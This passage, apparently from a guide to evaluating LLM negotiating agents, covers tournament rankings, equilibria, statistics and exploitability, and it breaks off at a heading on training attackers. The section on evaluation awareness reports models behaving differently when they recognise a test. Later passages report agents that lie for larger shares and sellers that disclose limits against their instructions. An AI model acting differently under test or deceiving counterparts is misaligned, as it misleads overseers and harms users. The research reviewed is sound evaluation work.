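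Agents that appear to reason well don't necessarily reach good deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) made agents state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual turns then looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. An evaluator who graded the reasoning would have reported an improvement that didn't benefit the agents' users.

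### Selfish and fair instructions

A prompt can tell an agent to get as much as possible for itself, to find a deal that suits both sides, or nothing about its attitude. Results from one kind of prompt can't show how selfish a model would be under another. Albayaydh and Zhao's free-text prompt told agents to find a division that both found acceptable. Agents that reached deals achieved about 75% of the highest joint value, which is what they would have got by splitting each good in half. They might have reached this result because they preferred equal shares, because the prompt suggested them, or because they failed to see the better trade.

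Models also act differently when given the same attitude, so giving them the same instruction doesn't make them comparable. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who receives a multiple of it and decides how much to return. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that, when told to be selfish, ChatGPT with GPT-4 sent 23% of its money and Google's Bard sent about 49%, close to what people sent.

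Bianchi and colleagues gave GPT-4 stronger characters to play, telling it either to be cunning and insult its opponent or to pretend to be desperate and beg. In the game of dividing $100, the cunning version got more than half in 82% of the games that did not end in a tie. Its average payoff was still about $49, the same as without the instruction, because more games ended with neither side getting anything.

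Telling an agent to be selfish also doesn't fix poor reasoning. When GPT-4 played a buyer who valued an item at ten times the seller's cost, it answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of games. Telling it that the buyer was self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 made these seemingly kind offers because it treated negotiating as meeting in the middle, even when the seller's price was already far below what the buyer would pay.

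### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that a negotiation is simulated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. In all six, a classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with an accuracy score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore carry information about being tested, but this result doesn't show that the information affects their behavior.

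Other experiments suggest that they sometimes do. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that, in a task involving bets and donations, adding a note that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested. It treats the rate of such remarks as a lower bound on how often models notice a test, since a model can notice one without mentioning it.

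The character that a prompt describes may matter too. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character prompted to be sceptical spoke most openly about being tested. Each character answered every question once, in a single long conversation, and its suspicions grew as it went on. This is weak evidence about personality, but another reason to start each session afresh.

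Evidence from bargaining itself is thinner. The clearest case is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. GPT-4 accepted nearly every offer above zero, the rational choice in game theory, and sometimes named the game in its reasoning. Bianchi and colleagues then added a turn, which reversed the players' roles at the end. The last player still gained from accepting anything above zero, but GPT-4 became less likely to accept as the offer got less fair. An evaluator could have concluded that GPT-4 cares only about money or that it cares about fairness, depending on which version they used.

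An evaluator could check whether an agent behaves differently when told it is being tested by running the same scenarios with and without a note saying so. If the agent lies less or concedes more with the note, its laboratory results may overstate how honest or cooperative it would be in real negotiations.

### Separating skill from luck

Even with a sound set-up, an agent can seem more skilled because of its turn order or role. In one of NegotiationArena's trading games, GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive games against Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 went second, but Claude won 72% when it went second. GPT-4 won 52% averaged over both orders, so most of its apparent advantage came from going second. To account for such effects, Davidson and colleagues had each model play both sides and both starting positions.

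Every agent should also face the same scenarios. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, every pairing of models negotiated over the same products, so no model could do better by drawing easier products. NegotiateBench also gives every program the same random data and swaps the roles.

An LLM can answer differently each time, so evaluators need repeated sessions. Davidson and colleagues ran at least 25 for most models but only about 15 for GPT-4, because it was expensive. They also used a temperature of 0.2, which makes answers vary less than the standard 1.0 that Liang and Xu used. The lower setting needs fewer repeats but may not match how people use the model. Evaluators also need varied scenarios, because even a thousand sessions of bargaining over one lathe would provide very little information about how a model negotiates contracts.

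Albayaydh and Zhao's results show how many sessions a small difference requires. With the fixed format, the smaller Llama averaged 75.8% of the best possible joint value, and with the checking program it averaged 78.2%. The standard deviations, which measure how much individual sessions varied, were 0.152 and 0.083. With 30 sessions in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.152² / 30 + 0.083² / 30) = 0.032

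The measured difference is 0.024, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.09. The checking program might have improved the average, worsened it or left it unchanged.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of sessions needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *d*²

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations. With the values above, this gives:

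| True difference in score | Sessions needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 95 |
| 0.024 | 409 |
| 0.01 | 2,352 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of sessions needed. Using the same scenarios in both conditions can reduce that number. An evaluator can then subtract one score from the other for each scenario and test whether the average difference is zero, which removes the variation caused by some scenarios being easier than others. If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 409 sessions per condition would fall to 237.

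The checking program's effect on consistency is more convincing than its effect on the average. It nearly halved the standard deviation for the smaller model, which is unlikely to be chance with 30 sessions each. For the larger model, the standard deviation fell only from 0.066 to 0.058, which could easily be chance, although Albayaydh and Zhao say the effect appeared in both.

Comparing many models also produces false positives. Nine models make 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The Holm correction, which Liang and Xu used when testing the effect of the discount factors, deals with this by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest and giving each its own threshold. With 36 comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.05 / 36, the next at most 0.05 / 35, and so on. The first result to miss its threshold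 and all those after it count as not significant.

Finally, the model itself may change. Sehgal and colleagues ran follow-up tests months after the original ones and found that results in the condition without time updates had shifted, so they compared each new condition only with sessions from the same batch. They left one small Qwen model out of the follow-up because its original host no longer offered that version and the same model from another host did not reproduce the earlier results.

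Evaluators should therefore record the exact model version, host, date and settings, and keep each session's full transcript with the scenario used. Albayaydh and Zhao had transcripts of the two deals their software missed, but they could not score those deals because they had not recorded which values the agents were using.

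## Running a tournament and reading its ranking

In ANAC 2011, Gahboninho won the qualifying round by a wide margin and HardHeaded won the final. Baarslag and colleagues published how each finalist scored against every other, so readers can work out where HardHeaded's lead came from and how small a change would have reversed it. Tournaments between LLMs produce the same kind of ranking, which needs the same careful reading.

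### Eighteen entrants and two rankings

Eighteen teams each submitted an agent and a scenario. In the qualifying round, every agent negotiated with the 17 others in all 18 scenarios, once on each side. That makes 18 × 17 × 18 = 5,508 negotiations, and the organisers ran each three times, for 16,524 in total. At up to three minutes each, these could have taken 34 days on one computer, so the organisers used five.

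The eight agents with the highest average utility reached the final. Their teams saw the detailed results and had two weeks to improve their programs. One full round of the final used the finalists' eight scenarios and took 448 negotiations. The organisers ran three rounds for the competition, and the researchers later ran 30 to get more precise averages, which are given here. Neither stage counted negotiations between two copies of the same agent. The last two columns of the table are derived from the published scores for each pair.

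| Agent | Qualifying round | Final | Final with self-play added | Opponents' average in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.727 | 0.609 |
| Gahboninho | 0.756 | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.647 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.701 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.842 |
| AgentK2 | 0.702 | 0.681 | 0.685 | 0.703 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.685 | 0.680 | 0.681 | 0.723 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.690 | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.658 |
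| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.686 | 0.678 | 0.673 | 0.694 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.706 | 0.617 | 0.614 | 0.635 |

Gahboninho led HardHeaded by 0.048 in the earlier round but trailed it by 0.009 in the final, and ValueModelAgent fell from third place to last. Baarslag and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change of winner. The final used fewer scenarios, which may have suited HardHeaded. It also excluded the ten weakest agents, and Gahboninho had scored particularly well with them in the pool. The teams may also have changed their programs in the two weeks between the rounds. Because these changes coincided, it's impossible to tell from the results how much each one mattered. An evaluator could find out by first running the unchanged programs on the final's scenarios and then removing the weak agents.

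The differences between the agents ranked fourth to seventh in the final were not statistically significant, so their order means very little. BRAMAgent, for example, was fourth after the original three rounds and sixth after 30.

The gap between the top two looks more reliable, at least for these eight scenarios, because their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.745 to 0.752 for HardHeaded and 0.738 to 0.742 for Gahboninho). The intervals measure only how much the averages vary when the same agents repeat the same scenarios. HardHeaded had the best score in just three of the eight, so a different set of scenarios could easily have produced a different winner.

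The last column is the most relevant to cooperation. HardHeaded's opponents averaged 0.609, less than any other finalist's, while IAMhaggler2011's averaged 0.842. A ranking by the two sides' combined utility would have put IAMhaggler2011 first with 1.53 and HardHeaded sixth with 1.36.

### The effect of self-play

When a tournament leaves out self-play, no two agents face the same opponents. HardHeaded was the toughest opponent in the final, and every other agent had to negotiate with it, including Gahboninho, which scored 0.574 against it. Against the six agents both met, Gahboninho averaged 0.767 and HardHeaded 0.756, so HardHeaded's overall lead came entirely from their meetings with each other.

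The researchers ran the missing negotiations after the competition. Two copies of HardHeaded averaged 0.576 each, and two copies of Gahboninho averaged 0.713. HardHeaded's other seven scores add up to 5.241 and Gahboninho's to 5.176, so the averages over all eight opponents are

HardHeaded: (5.241 + 0.576) / 8 = 0.727

Gahboninho: (5.176 + 0.713) / 8 = 0.736

and the order reverses. It doesn't take a full eighth of the weight to do this. Gahboninho moves ahead once copies make up more than about 6% of an agent's opponents.

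The two agents' designs help explain the difference. HardHeaded lowers its demands on a preset schedule and profits when the other side adapts. A second HardHeaded doesn't adapt, so two copies never reached a deal in the Energy scenario, where HardHeaded averaged 0.637 against the other finalists. Gahboninho begins by testing its opponent. It gives up almost nothing if the opponent seems willing to concede, but gives way to avoid a breakdown if the opponent stays firm.

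Baarslag and colleagues left self-play out of the ranking because counting it would arguably have introduced a bias. For example, programmers could write an agent that recognises its own copy and is generous only to that copy. ANAC's rules already banned agents built to help a particular other agent, a form of collusion that had appeared in prisoner's dilemma competitions in 2004 and 2005.

The case for including self-play is stronger for LLMs, because many buyers and sellers use the same few models and their agents will meet copies of themselves. A sensible weight for self-play is the share of meetings the evaluator expects to be between copies. But self-play can't replace cross-play. Two copies share habits and may understand each other better than they understand another model. Their average scores also can't show whether the agent exploits others or lets them exploit it.

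### From a payoff table to an equilibrium

An average gives every opponent in the tournament the same weight. But if people could choose which agent represents them, they would drop the ones that did badly, and the remaining agents would then face a different pool. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Baarslag and colleagues took over from research on the Trading Agent Competition, works out where this would lead. It has five steps:

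1. Run every pair of agents, including each agent with its own copy, and put the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Pick a line-up, meaning a choice of agent for each player. For each player, check whether another agent would score higher while everyone else stays the same. The researchers counted only statistically significant gains.
3. Make the switch that gains most, and repeat from the new line-up.
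4. Stop when no player can gain by switching, which is a Nash equilibrium, or when the switches start going round in a circle, which is a best-reply cycle.
5. Do this from every possible starting line-up and count how many lead to each end point. This set of starting points is the end point's basin of attraction.

Here is the part of the 2011 payoff table for four of the agents. Each number is the row agent's score against the column agent, averaged over the eight scenarios.

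| | Gahboninho | HardHeaded | AgentK2 | Nice Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gahboninho | 0.713 | 0.574 | 0.744 | 0.728 |
| HardHeaded | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.732 | 0.764 |
| AgentK2 | 0.633 | 0.556 | 0.710 | 0.793 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.683 | 0.634 |

Suppose one player uses Gahboninho and a second uses Nice Tit-for-Tat, an agent that answers concessions with concessions. The first player gets 0.728 but can get 0.793 by switching to AgentK2, the 2010 winner entered again unchanged. That leaves the second player with 0.683, which rises to 0.744 if they switch to Gahboninho. The first player then gets 0.633 with AgentK2 and can get 0.716 by switching to Nice Tit-for-Tat. After these three switches, the players have swapped their original agents.

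With all eight finalists available, every possible starting pair leads into this cycle. HardHeaded, which won the competition, is not in it. If both players start with HardHeaded, each gets 0.576, and either can raise its score to 0.651 by switching to TheNegotiator.

The competition had eight players, who could form 6,435 different line-ups by choosing among eight agents. A payoff table with 64 entries is enough to score them all. ANAC's negotiations are one-to-one, so an agent's tournament score is the average of its entries in that table.

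The researchers found one equilibrium, with seven players using Gahboninho and one using Nice Tit-for-Tat. A Gahboninho player in this line-up meets six copies and one Nice Tit-for-Tat, so it scores

(6 × 0.713 + 0.728) / 7 = 0.715

If it switched to HardHeaded, it would score

(6 × 0.706 + 0.764) / 7 = 0.714

The player using Nice Tit-for-Tat gets 0.716 and would get 0.713 by switching to Gahboninho. No player gains by switching, but the margins are tiny, and slightly different measurements could have produced a different equilibrium.

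Only 37% of the starting line-ups lead to a stable line-up. The other 63% lead to a best-reply cycle, and HardHeaded has the highest score in every line-up of that cycle. Baarslag and colleagues call Gahboninho robust because it appears in most of the stable line-ups. That description is fair, but it means that players would keep choosing Gahboninho, not that it would win the tournament.

Baarslag and colleagues considered only line-ups in which each player uses a single agent. If players could choose at random, for instance by using each of three agents a third of the time, an equilibrium would always exist. They left out random choice because people usually want a representative whose behaviour they can predict.

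Averaging over the eight scenarios also hides large differences between them. In the Energy scenario, every starting line-up leads to seven Gahboninhos and one HardHeaded. The single HardHeaded wins because the other seven concede to it. A second player who switched to HardHeaded would do worse, because the two HardHeaded agents would get nothing from each other.

In Grocery, where most possible deals waste a lot of value, 54% of the line-ups lead to all eight players using IAMhaggler2011, the agent that took third place in the final and left its opponents the most value. The other 46% lead to a cycle of tougher agents, which can do badly here because they seldom reach deals in which both sides gain. An evaluator who analysed only Energy would conclude that being tough is an advantage when few others are, but the Grocery results favour cooperative agents much more.

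### Choosing which model to send

With LLMs, choosing a strategy means choosing which model will negotiate. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine LLM variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple programs with fixed rules, all bargaining over how to divide a set of items. They call each LLM a meta-strategy because it reads a description of the situation and then produces its own way of negotiating.

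The researchers looked for equilibria of this game and judged the agents in equilibrium by three measures. Regret is how much less an agent gets than the best available choice would get if the other players kept their choices. In the eight-player equilibrium from ANAC's results, one player faces seven Gahboninhos, and its best choice is Nice Tit-for-Tat, which would get 0.716. HardHeaded would get 0.706, a regret of 0.010, and IAMhaggler2011 would get 0.634, a regret of 0.082.

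Welfare measures how well the parties do together. A division is envy-free if each party likes its own items at least as much as the other's. If one party gets a tent and the other a bicycle, and neither wants to swap, the division is envy-free even if the party with the tent is much happier.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid program called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. These models are now old, so the ranking matters less than how the researchers found the weaknesses. If the pool had contained only fairly accommodating LLMs, the Gemini and Claude models might have looked fine. Tough takes little compute to run, and any tournament between LLMs can include a program like it.

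Smithline and colleagues also tried prompts with increasing amounts of strategic guidance and found that more guidance reduced obvious mistakes. For this kind of analysis, one model run with two different prompts counts as two players, and each needs its own row in the payoff table.

They used bootstrapping to see how certain their estimates were, drawing new samples from the measured results many times and repeating the analysis on each. This is particularly useful for equilibria. In the ANAC example, a difference of about 0.001 decided whether a player would switch, and readers would not learn this if an evaluator reported only the final equilibrium.

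*CoopEval* (2026) builds a similar table for social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses an LLM to play for it. The table marks a player's payoff from mutual cooperation and its payoff in the original game's Nash equilibrium, which makes it easy to see which pairs of models cooperate.

### PieArena: copies, rivals and people

Zhu and colleagues had their 13 models negotiate with copies of themselves and with each other, and GPT-5 also faced business students. In the self-play test, copies of a model negotiated a job offer with several issues, and the score was their joint gain as a percentage of the highest possible. Twenty-three pairs of students averaged 87%, compared with 96% for GPT-5, 80% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

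In cross-play, every model met every other model six times in each role in each of three scenarios, and was scored on its share of the joint gain. Zhu and colleagues place Claude Opus 4.5 among the leading models in the two scenarios with several issues, although in self-play its copies had created significantly less value than the students did. The comparison is loose because the job offers in self-play and cross-play were similar but not identical. It still suggests that a model can be good at getting a large share from others but poor at finding deals that increase the joint gain.

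To rank the models, the researchers estimated a skill number for each one. Their formula for the share that the first side can expect is

expected share = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), with *z* = θ₁ − θ₂ + γ*x* + φ

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' skills, *x* is 1 if the first side speaks first and −1 if it speaks second, γ is the effect of speaking first, and φ is the advantage of the first side's role in that scenario. In the scenario with only a price to settle, they estimated γ at −0.158 and φ at 0.477. If two equally skilled models negotiate, the one in the better role can expect 65% of the gain when it speaks second and 58% when it speaks first. The other model gets 35% or 42% and would look less skilled in a ranking that ignored roles.

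Speaking first was a disadvantage here, but in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament the side that named the first price did better. The results may differ because a negotiator can speak first without naming a price. Evaluators should measure the effect in their own set-up before correcting for it.

Many LLM leaderboards use Elo, the chess rating system, which updates ratings after each game, so the result depends on the order of the games. If two equally rated players beat each other once, the more recent winner ends up ahead, because beating a higher-rated player earns more points. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting all the negotiations at once. They also use the size of each share, whereas a simple win-loss model would treat 51% and 95% as the same result.

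They tested the methods on negotiations held back from the fitting:

| Method | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|
| Elo | 16.9 points |
| Win-loss model | 16.5 points |
| Their model without role and order | 15.9 points |
| Their full model | 13.8 points |

The full model is better, but its average error of nearly 14 percentage points is still large. The skill numbers describe how models do over many negotiations and only roughly predict the result of a single negotiation.

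A deeper limitation is that the formula gives each model just one skill number, which implies that the top model should get the largest share against every opponent. This is not always true. In ANAC's 2011 payoff table, six different agents had the best score against at least one of the eight finalists.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found something similar with 18 LLMs that ran simulated businesses and bought goods from suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the largest share of each bargaining range, 81%, and Kimi K2.6 the smallest, 60%. The choice of model mattered about four times as much as the type of supplier, but a model's rank could still move by up to thirteen places between supplier types. A firm that buys mostly from one type of supplier would do better to look at the results for that type than at the overall ranking.

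The agents in that test could also choose their suppliers. The toughest of the six honest types made up 11% of the honest suppliers but received only 4.8% of the spending. In a round robin, agents can't avoid difficult opponents because everyone meets everyone. Avoiding tough suppliers may be good business, but it is a different skill from bargaining with them. If the evaluator lets agents choose and then averages over completed purchases, the average can hide an agent's weakness at bargaining with tough suppliers.

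A leaderboard position also reflects the whole agent, not just the model. Zhu and colleagues added a program that tracks what the other side seems to want and plans each round. With it, ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh in the scenarios with several issues. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80% to 90% of the possible joint gain, while GPT-5, which had little room to improve, rose from 96% to 97%.

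Their ranking also slightly rewards conduct that most users wouldn't want. Agents that lied more than their opponents, or had a worse reputation, tended to get a larger share. A typical difference in either was associated with a difference of about two percentage points in share. Language models judged both qualities, and the correlation doesn't prove that the lies worked. Deal rates ranged from 79% for ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

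GPT-5 got 60% of the gain in 68 sessions of negotiating the price of a property with the students. But the students were always the sellers, so GPT-5's role as buyer may account for part of this. In a job negotiation with several issues, the researchers assigned the roles at random, and the students got 54% over 40 sessions, which is not significantly different from half. The students had also just had lessons in this kind of negotiation. Because role assignment and the students' preparation differed between the two tasks, these results don't establish that GPT-5 is better at haggling than at trading issues.

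### Fifteen thousand negotiations and five models

In December 2026, Yale University publicised a tournament between "five leading AI models". Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) repeats the university's description of the results as "some of the clearest answers yet" on which AI system comes out ahead. The figure of 15,000 matches the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues at Yale reported in April, which o3 won as both buyer and seller. The five models in that tournament date from 2025, so its ranking doesn't show which system is ahead now.

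The explanation for o3's success may outlast the ranking. A seller doesn't know how much a buyer is willing to pay. If it starts very high and comes down in steps, a buyer who badly wants the item may accept early at a high price, while one with a lower limit waits for a lower offer. Economists call this price discrimination, and it can raise both the seller's profit and the number of deals. A buyer can do the reverse by starting low and going up. An agent that quickly concedes most of the way gives up this chance, because it never finds out whether the other side would have accepted a smaller concession.

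The tournament included self-play. Self-play changed the order at the top of ANAC's final, but it can't change the order in a ranking by share of surplus, because the two shares in a deal between copies of any model average 50%. When two copies of o3 made a deal, for example, the seller got 68% and the buyer got 32%. Including self-play with equal weight therefore pulls all the models' averages towards 50% without changing their order. It can change a ranking that counts failed talks as zero, since some models may reach fewer deals with their copies than others do.

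The choice of products affects how different the models appear. The stronger models got a similar share of the surplus on cheap and expensive products. The weaker ones did well only on expensive products, where the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits was wide and left room for mistakes. A tournament with mostly expensive products would therefore make the five models look more alike.

Playing every pairing also reveals behavior that a test against one fixed opponent would not show, such as o3's tendency to draw sellers into deals below their own limits. But all the players in this tournament were LLMs, so the results don't show how o3 would do against a program that never concedes, or whether a simple program would have come second.

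### Strategies that nobody entered

An equilibrium among the agents in a tournament may not hold when other agents are available. Baarslag and colleagues' analysis shows how much the set of agents matters. They first let the eight players choose only from the final's top three agents, HardHeaded, Gahboninho and IAMhaggler2011. Of the 45 possible starting line-ups, 92% lead to all eight players using Gahboninho, and the other 8% lead to six using HardHeaded and two using IAMhaggler2011.

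When the other five finalists became available, both equilibria disappeared. If everyone uses Gahboninho, one player can gain by switching to Nice Tit-for-Tat, which came seventh in the final. The gain is only 0.003, but that is enough to break the equilibrium. An agent that does poorly on average can still be the best reply to a particular opponent, so an evaluator who keeps only the top few agents for this analysis may exclude some that would change the equilibria.

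No tournament can include every possible strategy, especially with LLMs, where each new model, prompt or surrounding program creates another player. Evaluators can at least include simple baselines such as MiCRO and a few strategies that are likely to cause trouble, such as a program that never concedes. Whenever they report an equilibrium, they should name the agents they included.

An agent can be added without rerunning the existing negotiations. A ninth agent in the 2011 table would only need to negotiate with the eight existing agents and with a copy of itself. The new agent would break the eight-player equilibrium if it scored clearly above 0.716 against Gahboninho, because the player using Nice Tit-for-Tat would then switch to it.

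The analysis also assumes that people will switch to whichever agent scores best, but companies may keep an agent because it came with their software or because their customers trust it. If an evaluator knows which agents a client will meet, weighting the payoff table by that mix makes more sense. For a client whose opponents are half HardHeaded and half AgentK2, the best choice among the 2011 finalists is TheNegotiator, which finished fifth in the competition but averages 0.690 against this mix.

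## Testing for exploitability and overfitting to opponents

When Renting reran ANAC's 2022 contest, DreamTeam109Agent came third of 19 agents and SmartAgent came last. But when the two met, SmartAgent averaged 0.921 and DreamTeam109Agent only 0.445. No other agent scored as high against DreamTeam109Agent, and only one held it to a lower score. A good average can hide a weakness like this, because most opponents in a tournament aren't designed to exploit it. To find such weaknesses, evaluators can test an agent against opponents chosen or trained to exploit it. They can also check whether its results hold up against opponents it was not built for.

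### The attacker's gain and the agent's remainder

Exploitability is how much an opponent chosen to take advantage of an agent can gain at its expense. Let *a* be the tested agent, *b*₀ an ordinary opponent, and *b*\* the best-responding opponent, which gets as much as anyone can when it faces *a*. If *U*(*x*, *y*) is the average utility of *x* against *y*, then

attacker's gain = *U*(*b*\*, *a*) − *U*(*b*₀, *a*)

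what the agent has left = *U*(*a*, *b*\*)

Suppose the lathe buyer will accept anything if the dealer holds out long enough. An ordinary dealer settles for €1,000 and one week, which gives the dealer 0.7 and the buyer 0.6. A dealer who knows the buyer's habit holds out for €1,000 and four weeks, which gives the dealer 1, a gain of 0.3, and the buyer 0. If the buyer refused everything below its reservation value of 0.4, no dealer could get more than 0.7 and the gain would disappear.

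Both numbers matter because one side's gain in a negotiation need not equal the other's loss. The payoff table Baarslag and colleagues published for the 2011 finalists shows how much the two can differ. In the table below, the ordinary opponent is the average of the seven other finalists, and the attacker is the one that scored highest against the tested agent.

| Tested agent | Opponents' average | Best opponent's score | Attacker's gain | Agent's own average | What it has left |
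|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.842 | 0.913 (HardHeaded) | 0.071 | 0.686 | 0.611 |
| Gahboninho | 0.647 | 0.716 (Nice Tit-for-Tat) | 0.069 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| HardHeaded | 0.609 | 0.651 (TheNegotiator) | 0.042 | 0.749 | 0.783 |

The attackers gain almost the same from IAMhaggler2011 and Gahboninho, but IAMhaggler2011 falls 0.075 below its usual average and Gahboninho only 0.012 below. HardHeaded does better than usual against TheNegotiator, its most successful opponent, so TheNegotiator is not really an attacker.

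An agent can be hard to exploit and still negotiate badly. A Hardliner never concedes, so no opponent can exploit it, but it also loses every deal that requires a concession. An exploitability score is therefore useful only alongside the agent's results against ordinary opponents.

The seven finalists are also a tiny sample of the opponents someone could write. The true gain is the maximum over all possible opponents, so testing another attacker can raise the measured gain but never lower it. Any finite set of attackers therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

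An agent's own score against the opponent that does best against it can rise or fall when the set of opponents changes. In the 2011 competition, Nice Tit-for-Tat scored highest against Gahboninho, which got 0.728 itself. Without Nice Tit-for-Tat, the highest score against Gahboninho would have been HardHeaded's 0.706, and Gahboninho's own score would have been 0.574. It therefore makes sense to also report the agent's lowest score against any tested opponent. A mathematical proof can sometimes replace the search for opponents that exploit the agent, but only for the opponents it covers, and de Jonge's guarantee for MiCRO excludes opponents that go back on their own choices.

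### Two opponents that never adapt

The cheapest way to look for weaknesses is to use opponents with a fixed rule. Baarslag and colleagues did this with the 2011 finalists, measuring how far each agent's offers moved towards the other side. They called the measure the concession rate. If *m* is the lowest utility that an agent asked for in any of its offers, and *y* is the utility it would get from its opponent's favourite deal, then

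concession rate = (1 − *m*) / (1 − *y*)

with a maximum of 1. An agent that only ever proposes its own favourite deal has a rate of 0, and one that offers the opponent's favourite has a rate of 1.

Their example uses Nice or Die, where the three deals are worth 1, 0.3 and 0.16 to the agent. It proposes the first deal twice, then the equal deal worth 0.3, and then the first deal again. Its lowest demand is 0.3 and the opponent's favourite deal would give it 0.16, so its concession rate is

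(1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.7 / 0.84 = 5/6

Going back to the first deal doesn't change the measure, because the agent has already shown how far it was willing to go. This is also why the measure doesn't use the final result. If the talks had failed, both sides would have got 0 no matter who had conceded.

The concession rate doesn't count the deals an agent accepts. In the first lathe negotiation, the dealer accepted a deal worth 0.7 to it, but its concession rate is only 0.15 because it never proposed a deal worth less than 0.85.

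Each finalist faced a Hardliner and a linear Conceder, whose demands fall in a straight line until the deadline. The researchers wanted simple, predictable opponents so that the results would reflect the tested agent's behaviour. The opponents also had to keep negotiating long enough for the agent to reveal its strategy. An opponent that made random offers would have met neither requirement. Each pairing negotiated 30 times in each role in all eight scenarios.

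| Agent | Concession rate against linear Conceder | Concession rate against Hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Gahboninho | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| AgentK2 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

HardHeaded waited for the Conceder to concede, while IAMhaggler2011 conceded almost halfway to it, even though the Conceder was going to give in anyway. TheNegotiator was nearly as tough as HardHeaded against the Conceder but gave in completely to the Hardliner, which an evaluator who used only the Conceder would have missed.

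Against the Conceder, the agents that conceded least got the most utility. The concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in utility (R² = 0.86) among the eight finalists and five simple strategies. Against the Hardliner, agents that conceded more tended to do better, but the rate accounted for only 20% of the variation. The Hardliner accepts only its favourite deal, so an agent that concedes nine tenths of the way gets nothing. The outcome also depends on whether the agent accepts that deal, which the concession rate doesn't measure.

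In these scenarios, an agent in a single negotiation usually did better by giving in to a Hardliner than by walking away, because failed talks were worth 0 and the Hardliner's deal was usually worth something. An evaluator of LLM agents could set the reservation value, which is what an agent gets if talks fail, above what that deal is worth. Giving in would then clearly be an error, because the agent would do better by walking away.

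### How Gahboninho tested its opponents

Fixed opponents can't show whether an agent is good at making others give in, because they follow the same rule whatever the agent does. Gahboninho was built to make opponents give in. During its first few offers, it steadily lowered its demands to a utility of 0.9 and estimated the opponent's willingness to concede, mainly from how much the opponent's offers varied. It held firmer against opponents that seemed more willing to concede.

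The results for individual pairs fit this description. Gahboninho got more than its opponent against AgentK2, which adapts (0.744 to 0.633), but less against HardHeaded, which doesn't (0.574 to 0.706).

Baarslag and colleagues describe negotiating agents that try to work out whether an opponent is a teacher or a learner, that is, whether it will adapt to them. An opponent can win concessions from such an agent just by seeming unable to adapt. To test an LLM agent for this weakness, an evaluator needs at least one opponent that adapts and one that doesn't.

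### How readily language models give way

Several studies have found that LLMs concede more easily than their average results suggest. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, LLMs and purpose-built statistical agents. GPT-4o agents could match people's average gains, but did so by making generous proposals intended to be accepted, while people tended to look for fair exchanges. The statistical agents gained the most. The paper warns that conceding too readily invites exploitation, which a comparison of average gains would not detect.

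*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measured how long negotiators hold their position, using an index on which people scored between 0.64 and 0.72. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, yet its negotiations tended to end near $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, while people settled around $230,000. Failing to hold its position evidently did the buyer no harm in these sessions, but a firm seller might have made it pay much more, so the price alone is poor evidence that the buyer is hard to exploit. Some of the sellers also revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and the figures may not apply to current ones.

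Knowing what the other side wants doesn't necessarily help an agent negotiate. Cosentino and colleagues gave some agents information about their partner's preferences. The agents reasoned about it accurately, but often gave the partner what it wanted without getting enough in return. The better-informed side often got less for its concessions than the other side did. Final deals also depended heavily on the opening offers, so an opponent could gain just by opening far from the middle.

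*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that untrained LLM buyers in price negotiations often accepted bad offers within a few turns. Some revealed their budget or exceeded it to get a deal. The researchers attributed this to the models preferring an agreement over a good price.

These failures differ, so a single concession rate would not measure them all. A program can stop a buyer from exceeding its budget and block messages that state the budget outright. Accepting a poor price within the budget is harder to prevent, because sometimes it is the best deal available.

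### Training an attacker

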